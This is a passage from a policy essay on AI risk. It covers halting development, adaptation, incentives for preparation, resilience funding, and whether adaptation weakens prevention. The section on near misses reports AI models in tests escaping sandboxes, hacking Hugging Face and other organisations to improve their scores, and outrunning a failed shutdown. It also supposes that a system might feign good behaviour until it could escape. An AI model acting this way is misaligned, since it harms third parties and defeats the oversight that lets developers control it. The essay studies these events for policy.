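They think even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people. The worked example partly supports them. Suppose the worst case causes a loss of 100,000 instead of 500, and we can discover it only by using the technology. Releasing the technology then makes sense only if the chance of the worst case is below about 0.1%, so it hardly matters whether that chance is 10% or 1%.

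But the same calculation would justify halting any technology that could conceivably cause a catastrophe, unless someone can show that the probability is below 0.1%. Wildavsky and Weiner's warning about exhaustion applies here. Advocates of a halt therefore need evidence that the danger is real, as well as an explanation of how bad it would be. Scher and colleagues try to provide that evidence by arguing from how training works, and they accept that bans are usually not the best way to handle dangerous technologies.

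### Toner's exception and the objections to a halt

Toner excludes AI takeover from her strategy of using adaptation buffers because people have no experience of machines more capable than themselves. They do have long experience of new technologies that put more powerful tools in the hands of criminals and terrorists, and they have usually adapted over time.

Toner is also more open to controls on chips for this purpose than for preventing misuse. Such controls cannot stop somebody from putting eight chips in a basement, but training the most advanced models may take hundreds of thousands of chips, which are much harder to hide. She also thinks that features built into chips might one day help verify an agreement between the United States and China.

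This advantage would shrink if a halt lasted for decades, because the forbidden level of capability would become cheaper to reach. Toner raises this objection to nonproliferation. The proposed ban on research is meant to prevent that fall in cost, but to enforce it officials would have to monitor what scientists write and discuss, as well as what is in their buildings.

Many people dispute the probability that the case for a halt relies on. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at every task, and most gave a lower figure. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that such estimates are too unreliable to guide policy, because forecasters have no record of similar events or tested theory to base them on. Their argument is a good reason to give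 little weight to the difference between 5% and 15%, but it does not show that the true figure is close to zero. A government that allows development to continue is also relying on a guess.

Enforcement would also concentrate power. Under the draft agreement, an executive council, with only the United States and China as members at first, would govern the arrangement with support from both countries' intelligence services. Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement would create some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think the present course creates more. If authoritarian rule became permanent, people could not recover from that either. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore a reason to avoid some ways of enforcing a halt, as well as a reason not to build superintelligence. Any agreement would need limits on its inspectors and a way to end it.

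A halt that depends so heavily on chips could fail all at once. Tracking chips might work because a few companies make the most advanced ones and the machines that produce them, but inspectors would miss training done by a new method that needed few chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that wider chip production or further progress in AI could make the agreement unworkable. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nonproliferation leaves society exposed if it fails. The same objection applies to a halt, because a country that had relied on it might have made few other preparations. But the objection holds only if other preparations could stop a superintelligent system. If they could not, even an unreliable halt might be worth having for the time it gains.

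The value of the halt also depends on what researchers can learn during it. If they can learn to control advanced AI by studying weaker models, the wait is valuable, as in the second row of the table. If they can learn only from the advanced systems themselves, a halt delays the risk without reducing it, unless it continues indefinitely. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing AI, which leaves researchers a good deal to study, but nobody knows how much of what they learned would apply to much more capable systems.

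### Whether small failures come first

Trial and error could still work against catastrophic dangers if smaller failures reliably came first and people acted on them. Airlines learn from near misses without waiting for a crash. AI developers had several near misses in 2026.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to be isolated from the internet, apart from limited access to an internal service for downloading approved programs. According to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and used it to reach other OpenAI systems and then the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, might have material related to the test, so they broke into its systems and took information that improved their scores. Hugging Face reported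 the attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

The immediate damage was limited, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it had received earlier warnings. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, quotes a *New York Times* report that two employees had told executives months earlier that the company was not monitoring its models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. The Stack, a technology news site, cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI was also warned, after models escaped in earlier tests, that its approach to training could lead to such an attack.

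Even when people notice a failure, they may draw the wrong lesson. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first treated the attack mainly as a security problem. The company later concluded that the models had resorted to forbidden methods because they were trying to solve hard tasks. A company that sees only a security problem will build stronger barriers, but may not change the training that led the models to bypass the old ones.

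OpenAI responded to the July attack by slowing some of its training. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model tries many approaches and receives rewards for the successful ones. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. OpenAI also slowed down because of early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in the company's own safety rules. The company also expanded its monitoring, which it estimates adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

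The new barriers soon failed. On 20 September, during a training task, a research model found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and decided not to resume training the model involved.

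In November, OpenAI described its revised safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises them. The company now trains its most advanced models without an internet connection. A central control system can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program did not include a way to stop it.

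This record gives some support to the view that society will learn from small failures. OpenAI twice gave up training time, and each failure led to specific repairs. The July agents operated over a weekend, but in September the company detected the escape within minutes and stopped it the same day. It has since replaced the shutdown that failed in September with one that works in seconds. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of any advanced reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

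The same events also support the opposite view. OpenAI ignored warnings that had done little harm and acted only after its models had attacked somebody else. Its first repairs left a gap that another model found about a month after the August announcement. After each pause it went back to training more capable models, so the safeguards had to keep catching up. The problem was not confined to OpenAI. According to TechSpot, Anthropic admitted that its own agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations.

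Other companies can learn from a failure only if they hear about it. Booth reports that the safety laws in California and New York require large developers to disclose an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Those thresholds leave out most of the small failures that would be useful as warnings. OpenAI disclosed the July attack voluntarily, and on 16 September it disclosed six more incidents and introduced a process for reporting them internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). But some reports came late, and Australian authorities did not hear until September that an OpenAI agent had bypassed restrictions on a government website in June.

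A company that heeds a warning alone may also lose ground to competitors that do not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that agreement may be difficult. According to TechSpot, Altman's support for a slowdown has already helped provoke an antitrust lawsuit. OpenAI now says it will press for international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop. These would reduce both problems if governments agreed to them.

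The hardest case is a system that gives no warning. The models in these incidents were trying to get better results on tests and tasks, and they left traces that people could find. A more capable system with aims of its own might recognise that a failed escape would lead to its shutdown, and behave well until an escape could succeed. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that no news is good news would then fail, because years without an incident could mean either that the safeguards worked or that the system was waiting.

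Developers can look for failures instead of waiting for them. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models search for ways to escape the environments where it trains other models. Such tests deliberately cause small failures that engineers can study and fix. They miss any escape route that the testing models can't find or don't report.

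## Who does the adapting, who pays, and whether it displaces prevention

OpenAI can look for escape routes on its own computers without anyone else's help. Most other preparations depend on organisations that do not build AI, such as hospitals, DNA suppliers and town councils. Somebody has to warn them, help them choose a response and find the money for it.

### Three steps and who takes them

Bernardi and colleagues describe an adaptation cycle with three steps: assessing risks, choosing responses, and carrying them out and measuring the results. Ideally, people assess a risk before the AI capability behind it has spread. In choosing a response, they need to weigh its cost, its likely effect and how much harmless activity it would obstruct.

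| Step | Who does most of it now | What is often missing |
|---|---|---|
| Assess risks | AI developers, government testing institutes, academics | Information about how people use AI after its release, and about small failures |
| Choose responses | Security companies, health agencies, scattered researchers | Trials that compare one response with another |
| Carry out and measure | Hospitals, utilities, banks, schools, suppliers | Staff, money and someone whose job is to check the results |

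Much of the first step depends on developers, because they know about a new model before anyone else. In 2024 Bernardi and colleagues complained that companies were releasing leading models before any public body had tested them, partly because it was hard to coordinate with institutes in several countries. Later that year the British and American institutes tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Developers including Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed a European code of practice that commits them to reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

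The last step is mostly up to others. A hospital that has to install a repair knows little about the AI model that found the flaw, and the model's developer doesn't know which hospitals run old software. Organisations also depend on one another in ways their plans may overlook. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work.

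### Why preparation gets too little money

Suppose a DNA supplier spends $200,000 a year on screening orders, and this lowers the expected cost of a deliberate outbreak by $5 million a year, 25 times what the company spends. Nearly all of that benefit goes to people who will never buy from the company, and it may lose impatient customers to a competitor that doesn't screen. Unless a law or a large buyer requires screening, its managers have little reason to pay for it.

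AI developers face a weaker version of the same problem, because they pay for only part of the harm their products do. A developer that expects to pay a tenth of any damage has a financial reason to spend up to $100,000 to prevent $1 million of damage. Stricter liability would raise that figure. Governments can also reward preparation, for example by offering tax credits or by promising to buy a vaccine or protective equipment that nobody has developed yet.

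Those who prepare do get some of the benefit. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, expects frequent accidents as companies add AI agents to already complicated systems. A company or country that handles accidents well could overtake one that adopted AI earlier. Suppose the first company gains 100 a year from its agents and loses 40 to accidents, while a competitor starts two years later, gains 90 a year and loses 10. The competitor catches up eight years after the first company started. This gives companies a good reason to protect their own operations, but little reason to protect strangers. Jackson's scenarios are also hypothetical.

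Kapoor and Narayanan add a political explanation in their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Building resilience requires the American government to pass laws, provide money, get its agencies to cooperate and send useful warnings to thousands of local organisations. They think it does these things badly because procedures added over decades let too many people block decisions. Restricting AI companies looks easier because the president can sometimes act alone and the burden falls on the firms that created the risk.

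This explanation is plausible, but it weakens their case for relying on resilience, because a government that has neglected preparation for this reason will still struggle after it decides to take preparation seriously. The American government took a step in the wrong direction in September 2025, when it stopped funding the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, through which state and local governments warn one another about cyberattacks. The centre now relies on membership fees, which the smallest and most exposed towns can least afford.

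### Plans for the day prevention fails

The leading AI companies publish safety policies that specify which test results would make them strengthen their safeguards or hold back a model. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, objects that these policies cover much less of what happens if the safeguards fail. For example, a model might copy itself out of its developer's control but be unable to improve itself, leaving it unclear how serious the danger is. Or a cyberattack might disable a biology laboratory's safety systems. The developer, the cloud provider, the regulator and the laboratory would all have to act, and they may not have discussed such an event before.

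Governments and regulators in other dangerous fields have agreed on some of this in advance. The International Health Regulations require a government to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may become an international emergency. Nuclear regulators grade accidents on a common seven-level scale, so that officials in different countries mean the same thing by a "serious incident". The United States assigns a lead federal agency to each kind of critical infrastructure.

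Mengesha proposes something similar for AI, called a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises. For each one, companies and government agencies would file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority could then look for gaps and conflicts, such as a cloud provider planning to shut down servers that a developer needs to trace an escaped model. Good plans could help a company win government contracts, and a company that ignored its own plan could forfeit a bond.

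The experimental support for this is indirect. Mengesha cites games by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg in which players could contribute money to avert a shared catastrophe. Cooperation collapsed when players did not know how much money was needed. A registry would show companies what others intend to do, but not how close the catastrophe was. Mengesha also admits that organisations might file plans they cannot carry out. Drills would expose some of these plans. OpenAI had an automatic shutdown in September 2026, but did not discover that it was faulty until a model had already got out.

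### What people are spending

The largest pledge, $25 billion, comes from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. The Foundation divides the money between AI resilience and a programme on life sciences and curing diseases, though the whole sum is often described as money for resilience. It has not published the split. WTOP, an American news station, reported that the pledge had no time frame. In March 2026, Taylor promised in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the next year, a sum that also covers work on jobs and community programmes.

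Grants are still small beside the headline figure of $25 billion. A few months after the resilience programme began, Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants, about half of 1% of that figure. The life sciences programme had announced $100 million in April, and Mahajan and Trefethen (2026) announced more than $125 million in additional grants in *Public Data for Health* in September.

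Zaremba's programme covers biological defence, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people and the safety of AI models. Its plans for protective equipment and cleaner indoor air are adaptation, but its research on making models truthful and controllable is closer to prevention. The total funding for resilience will therefore overstate how much goes to adaptation.

In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI separately promises $1 billion of help for those who protect essential services, including subsidised access to its cybersecurity models, training, technical support and partnerships. Some of this is a discount on OpenAI's own products, so it is worth less to a water company than the same amount in cash. The water company will also need staff to fix the flaws the models find.

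Government programmes aimed specifically at AI resilience are mostly much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists grants of up to £200,000 each, £4 million in total, from Britain's AI Security Institute. The American research agency DARPA is paying for tools that translate old programs into Rust, a programming language that rules out many memory errors. It also ran a competition for AI systems that find and repair flaws in important software. In the August 2025 final, the organisers planted 70 flaws, of which the systems found 54 and repaired 43.

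The same report compares such sums with the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. This comparison overstates the neglect, because much of the spending that helps a society adapt to AI is not labelled as AI spending. For example, Gartner, a research company, estimated that the world would spend about $213 billion on cybersecurity in 2025. But most of that money protects whoever spends it, so hospitals and small towns that cannot afford protection go without.

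### Measuring readiness

Better measurement could direct money to the weakest places. Gandhi and colleagues suggest, among other measures, counting a country's users of the programming site GitHub as a rough guide to how many security specialists it has. In their trial on Australia, they found useful health data in the Global Health Security Index, but no cybersecurity index that published its components in enough detail.

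That health index shows why such scores need caution. In 2019 it ranked the United States first of 195 countries for epidemic readiness and Britain second, yet both had high death tolls in the first year of Covid. In 2023 Jorge Ledesma and colleagues defended the index. After they adjusted for uncounted deaths and the age of each population, countries with higher scores tended to have lower excess mortality, though the United States was a striking exception. An index can measure whether a country has laboratories and written plans, but not whether its leaders will use them well.

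Gandhi and colleagues want developers to consider a country's readiness when they assess the risk of releasing a model. This makes sense in principle, but a developer eager to release would have a reason to prefer an index that overstates readiness. Using readiness scores to find gaps in a country's preparations is safer, because a mistake would then waste some money rather than lead to the release of a dangerous model.

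Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, examine how a company that supplies AI agents affects society. The company makes society more vulnerable as its agents spread into critical services. It can help customers cope by giving them tools to notice failures and recover from them, and help them adapt by discouraging risky uses and publishing what went wrong. Simons and colleagues tried the method on Microsoft's public documents, but such documents can only show that a company offers a monitoring tool, not whether its customers turn it on.

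### Who should carry the burden

One reason for judging companies this way is an objection to the language of resilience itself. Simons and colleagues acknowledge that this language can make a technology seem inevitable and shift responsibility to the people who have to live with it. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) puts AI literacy, job transitions and deepfakes under "AI resilience" and the safety of the company's models in a separate section. The company accepts duties of its own in the safety section, but the resilience section can be read as leaving the work to teachers, workers and viewers.

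The behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein made the general form of this objection in a 2022 article. They distinguished remedies that try to change individuals' behaviour within a system, such as calorie labels, from those that change the system, such as a sugar tax. They had long favoured individual remedies but now thought this had been a mistake, because the effects had been disappointing and companies that opposed regulation had encouraged the public to see social problems as matters of personal choice. The oil company BP, for example, popularised the idea of a personal "carbon footprint". *The I-frame vs. S-frame*, a commentary on their article, agrees but calls for a fuller explanation of why researchers keep choosing individual remedies.

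This objection is strong against relying on media literacy or on training staff to spot phishing, which made little difference in the hospital trial, but weak against adaptation in general. That is because passkeys, speed humps and DNA screening leave the dangerous technology in circulation but change the system and require little of individuals. Individual and system remedies can also support each other, as when information about smoking made voters more willing to accept tobacco taxes.

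Who pays for a measure is a separate question from where it acts. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most people whom fraudsters trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This rule is a form of adaptation, because it compensates victims after the fraud, but it also gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments. It doesn't apply to a company that sold voice-cloning software used in the fraud or a social network that carried the fraudster's advertisement.

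A levy on AI developers could also pay for defences, although money from the makers of a harmful product is not always spent on reducing the harm. In 1998 the big American tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years, which the states could spend as they liked. By 2024 the states were spending less than 3% of their income from the settlement and tobacco taxes on programmes to reduce smoking, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids.

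### Does preparing to cope weaken the will to prevent?

Bernardi and colleagues worried that readers would take their paper as a reason to care less about restricting dangerous capabilities, and wrote that adaptation should not leave developers free to take whatever risks they like. Climate researchers have had the same worry for decades, and some have tested whether it is justified.

The most discouraging result comes from six experiments on support for a carbon tax, which David Hagmann, Emily Ho and Loewenstein reported in 2019. Participants supported the tax less when they also learned of a cheap alternative, a "nudge" that would enrol households in green energy unless they opted out. This held in an experiment with people involved in policymaking. *The Uncontrollable Mortality Risk Hypothesis* cites the finding as a warning for public health, where advice to individuals is also easier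 to arrange than structural change. But the effect disappeared when Hagmann and colleagues told participants how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly.

Experiments on adaptation itself are more reassuring. In 2014 Lauren Evans and colleagues found that New Zealanders who had first considered how their area might adapt to climate change were more willing to cut their own emissions. A year later Amanda Carrico and colleagues found no sign that learning about adaptation reduced Americans' support for cutting emissions.

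Researchers have also studied how people react to more drastic remedies. Christine Merk and colleagues told some of their roughly 650 German participants about a scheme to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. Participants could then spend real money on carbon offsets, and those told about the scheme spent more. By contrast, Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues found that Americans who read about removing carbon dioxide from the air felt less threatened by climate change, which lowered their support for cutting emissions.

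The effect probably depends on what a plan implies about the danger. Residents who discuss where to build a sea wall have to imagine the flood, whereas a painless fix suggests that nothing serious is wrong. If so, telling voters that "society will adapt" to AI is risky, and telling them about a hospital's detailed plan for working without computers is much less so.

These experiments measured what members of the public thought or did shortly after reading something. They provide little evidence about a finance ministry that funds both strategies from one budget, or a company that points to its grants for resilience when it lobbies against a law. Either could displace prevention even if public opinion stayed the same.

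### When each strategy helps the other

Even a government that judged everything correctly would do somewhat less prevention once its preparations worked. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an attack that would cause a loss of 1,000. Prevention can halve the chance, and preparation can cut the loss to 400.

| | Expected loss without prevention | Expected loss with prevention | Gain from prevention |
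|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| Preparation in place | 80 | 40 | 40 |

If prevention costs 60, it is worth buying only when there is no preparation, so the two strategies are substitutes. But a government may give up prevention because somebody has promised preparation, and if the defences are never built, the expected loss is 200. A government should therefore test its defences before it relaxes a restriction, rather than rely on a budget announcement.

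Adaptation and prevention help each other when defenders have limited capacity. Imagine a national team that can restore three hospitals a week after cyberattacks. If criminals hit twelve hospitals a week, the team can promptly help a quarter of them. If restrictions on the criminals' tools reduce that to four, it can help three-quarters. The team also makes it easier to live with restrictions that don't stop every attack. Mengesha argues that governments without this capacity to respond have to rely increasingly on control, even where control cannot succeed.

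Selective access can also serve both prevention and adaptation. *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes how OpenAI offers its biology model, GPT-Rosalind, to vetted developers and American government partners who work on defences against disease. This keeps the model from some people who might misuse it while letting defenders use it. Postponing the release for everyone would give defenders only more time.

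Evasion is another reason to use both prevention and adaptation. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends that regulators combine prevention with coping when the people who operate a technology may react to a rule by getting around it or turning the public against it. An AI developer might move abroad to avoid a limit on training, and users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. Limits and safeguards may still reduce the number of dangerous systems, and defences such as DNA screening work against the rest wherever they come from. But attackers evade defences too, as the spam-advertised pharmacies did when they disguised their sales as groceries. The paper therefore recommends that regulators review their rules regularly, which requires somebody to keep measuring what the rules and the defences achieve.
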